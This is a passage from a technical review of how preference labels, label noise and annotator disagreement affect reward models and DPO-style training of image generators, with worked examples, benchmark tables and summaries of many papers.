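Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this "preference collapse". They point out that without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, even a 51-to-49 split would make the trained model always produce the majority's option. At $\beta = 1$, the outputs would match the 60-to-40 split only if the starting model produced both options equally often. If it produced A 10% of the time, training would raise that to just 14%.

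Random flips make this collapse less severe. At a flip rate of 22%, the 60-to-40 pair looks like 55.6 to 44.4, and image A ends with 90.5% instead of 98.3%. Cleaning the labels would therefore make the generator more one-sided unless the developer also raised $\beta$.

To match outputs to preferences, Xiao and colleagues replace the KL term with a reward for variety. The ideal model then produces each response in proportion to $e^{r}$, which gives 60 to 40 here. Since rewarding variety everywhere would also encourage nonsense, they apply the term only to responses to which the starting model assigns a reasonably high probability. In tests on two language models, the gap between the model's preferences and the reward model's fell by 29% and 41%. This method would be harder to apply to a diffusion model because the probability of a finished image is hard to compute.

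If 40% of labelers prefer the less popular of two images, a generator shouldn't necessarily show that kind of image 40% of the time. Some variety serves those labelers if they have a lasting taste for it, but every such image is a failure if they chose it because they misread the prompt.

### Hidden context and Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give a general account of what one reward learns from a mixed population. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is not an input to the reward model. It can be the annotator's identity, the criterion they had in mind or a momentary error. They prove that, with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley-Terry reward orders the options by their Borda count:

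$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b)$$

This is an option's average chance of beating the others in the set $\mathcal{A}$, and it is named after a voting rule. The theorem explains why flipping labels at random, all at the same rate $e$, leaves the order intact. The flips replace every win rate $p$ with $e+(1-2e)p$, so the higher average stays higher.

Borda count measures how often people prefer an option, not how strongly. Suppose 60% of people slightly prefer a photographic image to a cartoon, getting 1 point of satisfaction from the image and 0 from the cartoon, while 40% strongly prefer the cartoon, getting 5 points from it and 0 from the image. The cartoon gives more satisfaction on average, 2 points against 0.6, but the photographic image wins 60% of choices and gets the higher reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always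 recover the ranking by average satisfaction from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. Apart from some unusual cases, Borda count does give the same ranking as average satisfaction when the hidden variation is independent and has the same distribution for every option. Ordinary random error may meet this condition, but the variation in responses to a picture style that people either love or hate does not.

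The Borda order also depends on which options people saw. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) estimated how three political groups would rank the answers to 1,519 survey questions, then varied how often each answer appeared in comparisons. For 20% of questions, some change in these frequencies altered the Borda ranking. The concern applies to Pick-a-Pic, where the winning image stays on the screen and faces further opponents, so the comparisons are far from random.

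According to the same paper, training directly on preferences can favour mediocre options. In its example, one group strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count. The effect here is tiny, since medium summaries win only 50.3% of comparisons with each of the other lengths.

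Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much average satisfaction such methods can lose in the worst case. They give each person their own Bradley-Terry model, with satisfaction between 0 and 1 and a number $k$ for how sharply it determines choices. If each person supplies one comparison, some populations exist for which any method falls short of the best possible average by a factor of at least

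$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

At $k=5$, a person who gives one image the maximum and another zero chooses the first 99.3% of the time. The factor is then 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the achievable average. This limit is for the worst populations the theory allows, and real ones may lose much less.

### Distributions, linked labels and separate rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should output a range of scores for each option. In one version, it learns a mean $\mu$ and a spread $s$, and the probability of choosing $a$ over $b$ becomes

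$$P(a\succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. They tested this on HH-RLHF, in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The share of variation in scores that the model attributed to the responses themselves was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but 0.53 when the researchers mixed them. The model had detected the conflict without being told about it.

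A developer could then avoid images with a high mean but a wide spread. However, a wide spread may reflect confusion as well as taste, and this rule would discourage the images that a minority loves. The formula also treats the two scores as independent, although someone who likes one watercolour probably likes the next.

Liu and Okatani studied how people compare the materials in photographs. They collected five judgments for each pair and trained a network to predict the distribution of choices, which worked better than training on the majority's answer. But five votes give only a rough estimate of that distribution. If the population splits 80 to 20 on a pair, five voters will all agree about a third of the time.

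Labels are more informative when they record who gave them. Shirali and colleagues show that two labels from the same person are enough to estimate how much rewards vary between people, and they use this estimate to correct part of the error in DPO. If every group labels every pair once, a loss that uses only unanimous pairs would, given enough data, find the policy with the highest average reward after the usual penalty for departing from the reference model. They prove that with more than three groups, any loss that trains the policy directly, without a reward model, must discard the pairs on which groups disagree to find this policy. Training a reward model for each group and averaging the scores avoids discarding pairs, but requires enough labels from each group.

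In a test with three simulated groups of users, training on unanimous labels raised agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9% for a reward model and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. The groups differed only in the length of text they preferred, so the test gives little evidence of how easily developers could identify real groups.

Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy whose outputs do well in comparisons against any rival policy within the allowed distance of the starting model. It doesn't score individual options. Gölz and colleagues prove that its worst-case loss is about as small as possible, while the loss from standard reward learning can grow exponentially with $k$ or without limit. But this guarantee covers average satisfaction and doesn't protect minority tastes. With only two images and no penalty for moving away from the starting model, Nash learning would also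 give all the probability to the image that 60% prefer.

### What a flipped pair does in Diffusion-DPO

Diffusion-DPO has no separate reward model that developers could test before changing the generator. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) says that a flipped label becomes "a direct gradient on the policy".

Let $m$ be the generator's margin for image A over image B, the quantity inside the sigmoid in the Diffusion-DPO loss when A is the recorded winner. A label for A pushes $m$ up with weight $1-\sigma(m)$, and a label for B pushes it down with weight $\sigma(m)$. Suppose that 90% of careful choices favour A and the generator has reached the matching margin of 2.2. Each label for A now has a weight of 0.1 and each label for B a weight of 0.9, so nine correct labels for A balance one for B. With 22% of labels flipped, the average push is

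$$0.724\times 0.1 - 0.276\times 0.9 = -0.18$$

Training therefore lowers the margin back down to 0.96, the same reduced gap as before. During this decline, each flipped label for B makes the generator relatively worse at denoising the better picture.

If the flip rate is known, a different loss can cancel this effect on average. Write $\mathcal{L}(w,l)$ for the ordinary loss with the images in their recorded order and $\mathcal{L}(l,w)$ for the loss with them swapped. The aim is to find a combination $a\,\mathcal{L}(w,l)+b\,\mathcal{L}(l,w)$ whose average over random flips equals the loss on the correct label. This requires

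$$(1-e)\,a+e\,b=1, \qquad e\,a+(1-e)\,b=0$$

Solving for $a$ and $b$ gives the loss that Chowdhury and colleagues call robust DPO:

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}_e = \frac{(1-e)\,\mathcal{L}(w,l)-e\,\mathcal{L}(l,w)}{1-2e}$$

At a flip rate of 22%, the corrected loss is 1.39 times the ordinary loss minus 0.39 times the swapped loss. The correction adds $e/(1-2e)$, or 0.39, to the weight of every update, so each label has more influence on the generator than it does under the ordinary loss. In the example, labels for A have a weight of 0.49 and labels for B 1.29. The updates toward A and B balance at the correct margin, since $0.724\times0.49$ equals $0.276\times1.29$.

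The price is variance. For a given pair, the corrected loss has a variance of

$$\frac{e(1-e)\,m^2}{(1-2e)^2}$$

At a margin of 2.2, the clean loss on a correct label for A is 0.11. The corrected loss is −0.76 if the recorded label is right and 3.17 if it was flipped. Weighted by their probabilities, these average to 0.11, but any one pair gives a poor estimate. As the flip rate approaches one half, the denominator in the correction approaches zero and the variance grows without limit.

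The corrected loss also has no lower bound on a single label, so a flexible generator can keep reducing it by widening the margin in favor of the image labeled as preferred, even when the label is wrong. Chowdhury and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the model's scores are bounded. The risk is greatest when each pair has only one label, as in most large image collections, because there is no second label to offset a wrong one.

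Their guarantees also assume that labels flip independently at one known rate below one half, and that the starting model's outputs cover the relevant features well. In practice they choose the rate by cross-validation, testing several values on held-out data. A wrong rate can distort training. Suppose the true flip rate is 15% but the developer assumes 22%. If 90% of true preferences for a pair favor A, 78% of the labels will favor A. Unanimous preference for A would give the same 78% at the assumed rate, so the correction pushes the gap toward infinity.

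When Chowdhury and colleagues randomly flipped 40% of the labels used to train a model that writes film reviews, training with the corrected loss gave an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. Ordinary DPO on the flipped labels gave 0.88. The method assumes that labels are flipped at random, as they were here, so the test does not show how well it works when people really disagree.

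A more cautious alternative adds the swapped loss instead of subtracting it, with weights of $1-e$ and $e$. This keeps updates small but shrinks the reward gap further, from 0.96 to 0.51 in the example. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) instead trains against worst-case errors in the pairs and adds a setting that controls how much to trust the pairs.

Cho and colleagues drop the single flip rate and use the model's own margin to judge whether each label is correct, reversed or close to a tie. Their method then reinforces the label, reverses it or discourages a large margin, respectively. This allows for some pairs being harder to judge than others. But a label that contradicts the model may come from someone with unusual taste, and reversing it could train the model towards the opposite of what that person wanted.

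## What experiments on image reward models show

Developers can test a reward model before using it to train a generator. They have the model score both images in pairs that people have already judged, then count how often it gives the higher score to the image the person chose. Published accuracies range from little better than the 50% expected from guessing to about 85%, and much of this variation comes from the test labels.

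### More labels bring slow gains

Xu and colleagues trained ImageReward on subsets of their data. Its accuracy was 63.07% with a training set of 1k, 63.18% with 2k, 64.71% with 4k and 65.14% with 8k. These sizes appear to count prompts, each with about 15 pairs, so even the smallest set held roughly 15,000 pairs. BLIP, the network underlying ImageReward, scored 57.76% before any preference training. The first thousand prompts added 5.3 points, and the next seven thousand added 2.1.

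The choice of network mattered as much as the extra labels. A version built on CLIP reached 62.98% with 8k prompts, slightly less than BLIP with 1k. Overfitting also limited how much the labels helped, and Xu and colleagues got their best result by freezing 70% of BLIP's transformer layers.

Labels from other collections also help, but only slightly. When Ma and colleagues trained their HPSv3 model on ImageReward's labels alone, its accuracy on ImageReward's test set was 65.5%. Training on their full mixture of 1.5 million pairs, more than ten times as many, raised this to 66.8%. On Pick-a-Pic's test set, the mixture raised accuracy from 70.6% to 72.8%.

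The largest scaling experiment measures the tuned generator instead of the reward model's accuracy. Ban and colleagues saved copies of their Arena reward model after about 10,000, 100,000, 500,000 and 5.6 million votes, and used each copy to tune the generator with the same training recipe. An AI judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared each tuned version with the original generator. The tuned versions won 53.7%, 60.7%, 61.1% and 64.2% of comparisons. With 1,000 test prompts, each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the third version may be no better than the second. The last gain, which took eleven times as many votes, may also be partly due to chance.

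The 53.7% is weak evidence about small datasets. Training used batches of about a thousand pairs, so the first copy had received only about ten updates, whereas a developer with just 10,000 labels would train on them repeatedly. The curve might also look different under another judge. With Gemini as the judge, the generator tuned with the full Arena model had a higher win rate than the one tuned with PickScore (64.2% against 58.1%), but with GPT-5.4 the PickScore generator had the higher rate (61.1% against 56.1%).

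None of these experiments separates the effect of the number of prompts from that of the number of pairs per prompt. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) does so for text by holding the number of comparisons per prompt at 300 while increasing the total from 600 to 300,000. But a large reward model supplied the labels, so they do not reflect real disagreement among people.

### The limit set by the test labels

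A reward model that always gives the higher score to the image most people prefer will still be marked wrong whenever a test label came from someone in the minority or from a misclick. If each label is wrong with probability $e$, the model's measured accuracy is $1-e$, or 78% at the 22% error rate implied by ImageReward's agreement figures.

The limit is lower if some pairs are harder than others. Let $q$ be the share of people who choose the more popular image in a pair. The perfect model's expected accuracy is the average of $q$, and the agreement rate $a$ confines it to the range

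$$a \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[q] \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

ImageReward's agreement rate of 65.3% puts the limit on a model's accuracy between 65.3% and 77.7%. The limit is 77.7% if all pairs are equally hard, and 65.3% if people are either unanimous or evenly split on each pair. To exceed the limit, a model would need information about the person choosing.

On ImageReward's test set, ImageReward scores 65.1%, HPSv3 66.8% and MPS, the model built on the MHP dataset, 67.5%. These models could be close to the limit set by noisy labels or about ten points below it. The limit may be somewhat higher than the estimated range, because the test labels came from annotators who agreed more with the researchers. Newer models have improved far more on other test sets, so this one may have little room left for improvement. However, ImageReward was trained on labels from the same source as the test set,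 which may also explain why newer models gain less here.

Noisy test labels also make improvements look smaller. If a fraction $e$ of the labels are wrong and a model picks the better image in a fraction $m$ of pairs, its measured accuracy is $e+(1-2e)m$. With 22% of labels wrong, ImageReward's rise in measured accuracy from 63.07% to 65.14% would correspond to a rise from 73.3% to 77.0% on error-free labels.

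*RubricRM* (2026) shows how much the labels can affect a model's score. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 73.9% on GenAI-Bench, a set of about 1,700 comparisons, but 84.8% on a "verified" version. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 67.8% to 77.4%. If the verified version contains the same pairs with corrected labels, the results imply that 16% and 18% of the original labels, respectively, were wrong. If it also leaves out ambiguous pairs, some of the gain comes from an easier test.

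Benchmark builders can raise the limit by keeping only pairs on which annotators largely agree. For the three image and mixed-media generation tasks in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025) paid three professional annotators $85 an hour to rate each pair on a seven-point scale. They removed pairs with widely differing ratings, an average rating near the middle of the scale or a tied vote. About half the pairs remained, and agreement on the remaining text-to-image pairs was 95.3%. By the same formula, a perfect model could match up to 97.6% of individual judgments, and slightly more of the majority labels.

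That agreement rate is somewhat inflated, because the same three people's answers were used to choose which pairs to keep. If the public splits 60 to 40 on a pair, three people will all agree by chance 28% of the time, and in 23% of those cases they will all have chosen the less popular image. A new group of annotators would probably agree less often on the pairs that were kept.

Leaving out ties makes a preference test easier. The reward model in *Omni-Reward* scored 73.68% across nine text, image, video, audio and 3D tasks when every pair had a winner, but 65.36% when "tie" was a possible answer. *Omni-Reward* had already discarded 15% of examples because the annotators' preferences conflicted.

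### How HPSv3 allows for uncertain labels

An ordinary reward model gives an image one score. HPSv3 gives it a mean $\mu$ and a spread $s$, and treats the score as a random draw from the Gaussian distribution that these two numbers define. To predict a choice, it averages the Bradley-Terry probability over all the scores the two images might have:

$$P(x_1\succ x_2\mid c)=\iint \sigma(r_1-r_2)\;\mathcal{N}(r_1\mid\mu_1,s_1)\;\mathcal{N}(r_2\mid\mu_2,s_2)\;dr_1\,dr_2$$

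Training then minimises the negative logarithm of the probability given to the recorded choice. With no spread, this is the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

Suppose two images' mean scores are 3 points apart. With no spread in the scores, the model gives the higher-scoring image a 95% chance of winning, and a reversed label produces a loss of 3.05. If each score has a spread of 2, the predicted chance falls to 82% and the loss from a reversed label falls to 1.7. The size of that loss's gradient with respect to the gap between the means falls by more than half, from 0.95 to 0.43.

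The network can therefore reduce the influence of unpredictable labels by widening the spread. But its inputs are just the image and the prompt, so it can do this only for kinds of image or prompt that tend to produce unpredictable choices, and a misclick on an easy pair still has a strong effect.

Ma and colleagues compared this loss with the ordinary one on the same network and data. Accuracy rose from 70.6% to 72.8% on Pick-a-Pic, from 66.1% to 66.8% on ImageReward, from 76.3% to 76.9% on HPDv3 and from 85.3% to 85.4% on HPD v2. The largest gain was on Pick-a-Pic, where each label is one volunteer's choice, and the smallest was on HPD v2, where ten people ranked each test group. This fits the idea that the loss helps with noise, but most of the differences are small enough that repeated training runs are needed to confirm them. Replacing the seven-billion-parameter network with a two-billion-parameter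 one lowered accuracy on HPDv3 by 10.6 points, far more than the change of loss raised it.

### What the agreement filter throws away

HPSv3 also relies on cleaner labels. The 652,000 newly annotated pairs in its training data all passed the 95% confidence filter. Ma and colleagues selected pairs from HPD v2 using a filtering model they trained on a hand-picked "golden" set. Another 620,000 pairs, from Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward and Midjourney, went through neither filter.

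The confidence filter probably removes more pairs for subjects on which tastes differ, such as abstract art, than for subjects on which people agree. The filtering model can also reject a correct label simply because it conflicts with the preferences in the golden set.

The confidence filter also removes close pairs. Training on the near-unanimous pairs that remain does little to keep the gap between any two images' scores small, so the model may identify clear winners well but overstate small differences. This matters during policy optimisation, when the reward model compares several images from the same generator. The newly annotated pairs in HPDv3 instead compare images from different generators, or generated images with photographs.

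Hu and colleagues found that image pairs from a single generator are harder to judge. Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge they tested, chose the preferred image in 79.7% of pairs from different generators but only 70.4% of pairs from the same one. For Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model, accuracy fell from 71.0% to 59.1%. Ma and colleagues varied the network, loss and dataset in their ablations but not the agreement threshold, so their results do not show whether the benefit of cleaner labels outweighs the loss of close pairs.

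### Judges that write out their reasoning

A vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text, can instead write an argument before choosing. Gambashidze, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences*, trained such a judge by reinforcement learning on 16% of HPD v2's pairs. They noticed that the judge was less accurate when a frozen copy of the original model, the "listener", scored the images differently from the judge after reading the judge's reasoning.

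They therefore added the listener to the reward. The listener reads the reasoning without the final answer and gives a probability $p$ that the labelled winner is better. The judge's reward is

$$r = r_{\text{format}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{correct}} + 0.5\,\max(0,\;p-0.5)$$

where the first two terms are each 0 or 1. A judge that picks the labelled winner for unconvincing reasons gets less than one whose reasoning persuades the listener.

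This doesn't correct a wrong label, since the judge still earns the most by arguing for the recorded winner. But arguing convincingly for the worse image is presumably harder, so the judge probably earns less of the listener's part of the reward when the label is wrong.

Adding the listener raised accuracy on ImageReward's test set only from 67.2% to 67.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ordinary supervised training on HPD v2 had already reached 66.9%. The gain was larger on 5,139 newer pairs with at least 20 votes each and high agreement, where accuracy rose from 72% to 76% (±1.2 points for each figure).

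Gambashidze and colleagues also replaced the judge's written reasoning with the sentence "I have finished thinking." Without the listener reward, accuracy barely changed, from 72% to 73%, so the reasoning had apparently contributed nothing. With the listener reward, accuracy fell from 76% to 70%. The reward had made the judge depend on its reasoning, though 8.3% of the judge's answers still contradicted that reasoning, compared with 10.1% without the reward.

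An earlier version, trained on ImageReward's labels, gave each image an absolute score. It gave most modern images the maximum score and did little better than chance at telling them apart. This is another way that labels on images from old generators can become useless, even if each label was correct when someone made it.

### Results on current benchmarks

The table combines results from Ma and colleagues, Hu and colleagues, and *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), which tested Gemini 3 Flash as a judge. All figures are percentages of pairs.

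| Model | ImageReward | Pick-a-Pic | HPD v2 | HPDv3 | Multimodal RewardBench 2, text-to-image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no preference training | 57.1 | 60.8 | 65.1 | 48.6 | 51.0 |
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 61.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 | 54.0 |
| PickScore | 61.6 | 70.5 | 79.8 | 65.6 | 58.6 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 63.8 | 83.3 | 65.3 | 54.7 |
| MPS | 67.5 | 63.1 | 83.5 | 64.3 | – |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 | 60.2 |
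| Gemini 3 Flash | – | 70.3 | – | 65.6 | 70.8 |
| GPT-5 | – | – | – | – | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | – | – | – | 74.4 |

The 85.4% on HPD v2 is about as good as one person, since individual annotators matched the averaged ranking on 85.0% of pairs.

Specialised reward models do badly on Multimodal RewardBench 2, even though its labels are unusually clean. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because the models were trained on images from much older generators. Filtering the pairs also made the test harder. Before human annotation, nine AI judges compared every pair in both orders, and the team discarded any pair on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. This removed many obvious choices, so the scores understate how often a reward model would be right on ordinary pairs.

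*RubricRM* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored 74.4% on the text-to-image task. *MJ1* (2026) reports 77.0% across the benchmark's four tasks for a reasoning judge that uses only three billion parameters at a time. Gemini 3 Pro averaged slightly less, at 76.3%, and Hu and colleagues measured only 58.5% for an untuned Qwen model of the same size as the *MJ1* judge.

Asking a judge the same question repeatedly helps little. In Hu and colleagues' test, a majority vote over nine answers improved the stronger models by 0.8 to 1.2 points and did not improve the Qwen3-VL models. Most of the judges' errors must therefore recur from one answer to the next.

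Scores on the benchmark seem to predict how well an AI judge selects images. When seven judges each picked what they rated the best of eight candidates, those with higher benchmark scores generally picked better images, with a correlation above 0.8 on every task. When GPT-5 picked among images from the generator FLUX, the GenAI-Bench score rose from 73% to 79%.

### Biases that averaging does not remove

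HPSv3 is wrong on nearly a quarter of HPDv3's test pairs, yet its ranking of 11 generators has a correlation of 0.94 with people's ranking. Random errors largely cancel when scores are averaged over thousands of images. Biases remain after averaging, and researchers look for them using images that differ in only a few controlled ways.

*Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* gives the example of a prompt for an animal beside a pond, with a single small branch behind it. One image follows the prompt but shows a cockroach, while the other shows a cat and gets the branch wrong. Across three subject areas, a majority of human judges picked the correct image in 82% to 91% of such pairs. PickScore did so in 31% to 34%, HPSv2 in 25% to 38%, ImageReward in 48% to 62% and GPT-5 in 51% to 56%.

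Preference labels may not be the main cause. CLIPScore, which uses none, was right in only 25% to 32% of pairs, and PickScore and HPSv2 are both modified versions of CLIP. The human judges also had only to choose the image that better matched the prompt, while PickScore was trained to predict which images people like. That can depend on the subject, since many people prefer looking at cats to looking at cockroaches.

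Reward models also differ in which visual styles they score highly. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), which studies models that fill in missing parts of pictures, reports that HPSv2 gives higher scores to bright, detailed and vivid images, while PickScore gives higher scores to dimmer, simpler and more muted ones. Both models started from CLIP, so this difference probably comes from their preference data or training. Ma and colleagues found that a widely used aesthetic predictor strongly favoured oil paintings, so they trained their own before selecting photographs.

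*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) tested reward models on 16,000 edited images, made from 100 originals by changing 40 facial attributes to different degrees. The models favoured attractive faces whether the caption was generic, empty or written to describe the image. ImageReward was less affected than the others. It was also the best reward model in the test with typical but wrong images, despite its low accuracy on recent benchmarks. Both results could be due to its annotation instructions, which put the least emphasis on personal or aesthetic preference, or to its use of BLIP instead of CLIP.

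*Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) compared images that differed mainly in the subject's apparent race or gender and found that HPS and ImageReward generally ranked images of White people highest. If annotators share this preference, filtering their labels for agreement will preserve it.

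## Training on wrong or conflicting labels

Zhang and colleagues, who ran the poll about the girl who used to be a cat, also swapped the winner and loser in a random 10%, 20% or 30% of Pick-a-Pic's pairs. They then trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD1.5) and the larger Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) on the altered dataset with Diffusion-DPO. The table gives the average ImageReward scores of the models' images for 500 prompts not used in training. For SD1.5, it also includes two methods designed to handle wrong labels. Robust DPO uses the corrected loss from Chowdhury and colleagues, and Adaptive-DPO is Zhang and colleagues' own method.

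| Labels flipped | SDXL, Diffusion-DPO | SD1.5, Diffusion-DPO | SD1.5, robust DPO | SD1.5, Adaptive-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.51 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| 0% | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 10% | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| 20% | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| 30% | 0.66 | −0.05 | −0.02 | 0.31 |

Flipping 20% of the labels roughly halved SD1.5's gain from Diffusion-DPO. With 30% flipped, both generators still scored higher than before tuning. Zhang and colleagues stress that the score turns negative at this level, but zero has no special meaning on ImageReward's scale.

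The reductions in gain are close to what one would expect from counting correct and flipped labels. At the start of training, the generator is identical to its frozen copy, so each label has an equally strong effect, whether it is right or wrong. Flipping a fraction $e$ of the labels therefore reduces their net effect to $1-2e$ of its original strength, or 80%, 60% and 40% at flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. SDXL kept 78%, 53% and 42% of its gain, and SD1.5 kept 65%, 48% and 32%. Zhang and colleagues give no margins of error, so SD1.5's larger reductions could be due to chance.

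Random flips are a poor imitation of real disagreement. They affect obvious choices as often as close ones, while people mostly disagree about pairs that are hard to judge, where a swapped label does less harm. Real disagreement may be worse in other ways, because one Pick-a-Pic user with unusual taste may label many pairs in a long session, and shared biases don't cancel out. The experiment could therefore overestimate or underestimate the damage from real labels.

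The labels were already noisy before any were flipped. If 10% of them recorded a minority choice, flipping 20% of all labels at random would raise that share to 26% rather than 30%, because some flips would turn a minority label into a majority one.

### Giving doubtful pairs less weight

Adaptive-DPO relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn patterns that most labels support before they memorise the exceptions. A label that a partly trained generator contradicts is therefore suspect. The method compares the current generator with running averages of its earlier versions. For each pair, copy $m$ has a margin $\ell_m$, which measures how much more it favours the recorded winner than the original generator did. With $M$ copies, the method calculates

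$$c = 1-\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma(\rho\,\ell_m), \qquad s = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_m(\ell_m-\bar\ell)^2$$

where $\rho$ is a scaling constant and $\bar\ell$ is the average margin. The first number is high when the copies contradict the label, and the second is high when their margins vary. The pair's weight in the loss is then

$$W = \frac{1}{1+k\,s\,c}$$

For SD1.5, Zhang and colleagues set $k$ to 10, so a pair with $sc = 0.1$ counts half as much as one with $sc = 0$. They also set a wider margin for trusted pairs, but this added only 0.02 to the ImageReward score.

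Zhang and colleagues call the two numbers "intra-annotator confidence" and "inter-annotator stability", although neither uses information about annotators. Because the numbers are multiplied, $s$ would be zero and a label would keep its full weight even if every copy contradicted it by exactly the same margin. Still, in a check with 20% of labels flipped, pairs with a higher product were more likely to be flipped ones.

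With 30% of labels flipped, Adaptive-DPO kept 79% of its gain, compared with 32% for Diffusion-DPO. But it also had a large lead before any labels were flipped, scoring 0.43 against 0.16. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that Pick-a-Pic already contains many harmful minority labels, though the new loss might also train the generator more effectively for reasons unrelated to label noise. The result depends heavily on the formula. When they replaced the weight with a sigmoid version, the score fell to 0.07, below Diffusion-DPO's. On SDXL, Adaptive-DPO's lead with unflipped labels was much smaller, 0.95 against 0.87.

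Robust DPO's results are more surprising because its loss was designed to correct for random label flips, yet it never beat Diffusion-DPO by more than 0.06. One possible reason is that, while the margins between preferred and rejected images are still close to zero, the correction multiplies every update by the same factor, $1/(1-2e)$. The optimisers commonly used for these generators rescale updates according to their recent size, which would largely cancel that factor. The correction would then matter only once the margins had moved well away from zero.

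### Keeping the labels that five models confirm

An image can win a comparison even though its composition is worse than its rival's. Diffusion-DPO still trains the generator towards everything that distinguishes the winner, including the worse composition. *Learning from Noisy Preferences* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a form of label noise that produces conflicting gradients.

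For any one quality, divide the pairs into a share $p_a$ in which the winner is better on that quality and a share $p_c$ in which it is worse. Training on the first group pushes the generator towards the quality, and training on the second pushes it away. Let $m_a$ and $m_c$ be the sizes of those pushes. The variance of the push from one pair to the next is then at least

$$p_a\,p_c\,(m_a+m_c)^2$$

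Suppose each pair pushes the model towards or away from better composition with a strength of 1, and composition conflicts with the label in 30% of pairs. The average push towards better composition is then 0.4, with a standard deviation of about 0.92. *Learning from Noisy Preferences* attributes unstable training and poor final results to this variation, but averaging over a batch of 2,048 pairs would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.02. The weaker average is probably the greater problem, since flipping 30% of labels about composition alone would weaken the push just as much.

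Calling these labels noise is also debatable. Someone who accepts a clumsier composition to get the right number of boats has not made a mistake. Only pairs like this show how people trade one quality against another, because an image that is better in every respect would win whatever the person's priorities.

The proposed remedy, Semi-DPO, scores both images in every Pick-a-Pic pair with five models: PickScore, HPSv2, ImageReward, CLIP and an aesthetic predictor. It treats a human label as clean only if all five give the higher score to the image it marks as the winner. According to *Learning from Noisy Preferences*, 176,999 of 851,293 pairs pass, or about 21%.

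This test must reject many correct labels. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports the correlation between such scores and the human labels in Pick-a-Pic as 0.26 for PickScore, 0.13 for CLIP, 0.10 for HPSv2 and 0.01 for the aesthetic predictor. If the aesthetic predictor's vote is close to a coin toss, requiring its agreement discards about half of the pairs that the other models would have confirmed.

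Semi-DPO first trains the generator on the clean pairs alone. It then ignores the human labels on the other 674,294 pairs and uses the generator to relabel those pairs. At each noise level, the sign of the generator's margin between the two images determines the winner, and the size of the margin serves as the confidence in that label. *Learning from Noisy Preferences* divides the noise levels into intervals, each with its own confidence threshold, and uses only the labels that meet the threshold. One image can therefore win at the noisy steps, which determine the layout, while the other wins at the later steps, which determine the detail. A second round repeats the relabelling with the improved generator. The clean pairs stay in the training data throughout to keep the generator from reinforcing its own mistakes.

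On prompts from the HPSv2 benchmark, SD1.5 scored 0.14 on ImageReward before tuning and 0.34 after ordinary Diffusion-DPO. Training on the clean fifth of the data raised the score to 0.57, and the two rounds of relabelling raised it to 0.80 and then 0.82. These scores are not comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues, who measured −0.12 for untuned SD1.5 on a related set of prompts.

*Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) deals with a related problem, correcting errors in labels that a model supplies.

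### Changing the divergence

Discussions of DPO refer to two divergences that are easy to confuse. One is the KL penalty for moving away from the starting generator. *Generalizing Alignment Paradigm of Text-to-Image Generation with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Sun, Xia and colleagues) studies alternatives to that penalty. The other measures the mismatch between the recorded preferences and the generator's own during training. *α-DPO* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changes this second divergence and keeps the KL penalty.

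Let $u$ be the probability that the generator's margin gives to the recorded choice. The ordinary DPO loss is $-\log u$, which grows without limit as $u$ approaches zero. *α-DPO* derives this loss from the forward KL divergence, which becomes very large if the generator gives almost no probability to something the labels support. The generator must therefore make room for every recorded preference, including the mistaken ones. The replacement is a family of divergences controlled by a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. For one pair, the loss simplifies to

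$$\mathcal{L}_\alpha = \frac{1-\alpha+\alpha u-u^{\alpha}}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$$

The loss is at most $1/\alpha$, so a single wrong label can no longer make it unlimited. The method sets $\alpha=\mu u$ for each pair, with a constant $\mu$, so pairs that the generator contradicts get a small $\alpha$. *α-DPO* explains that a small $\alpha$ concentrates training on the most common preferences and reduces the influence of outliers.

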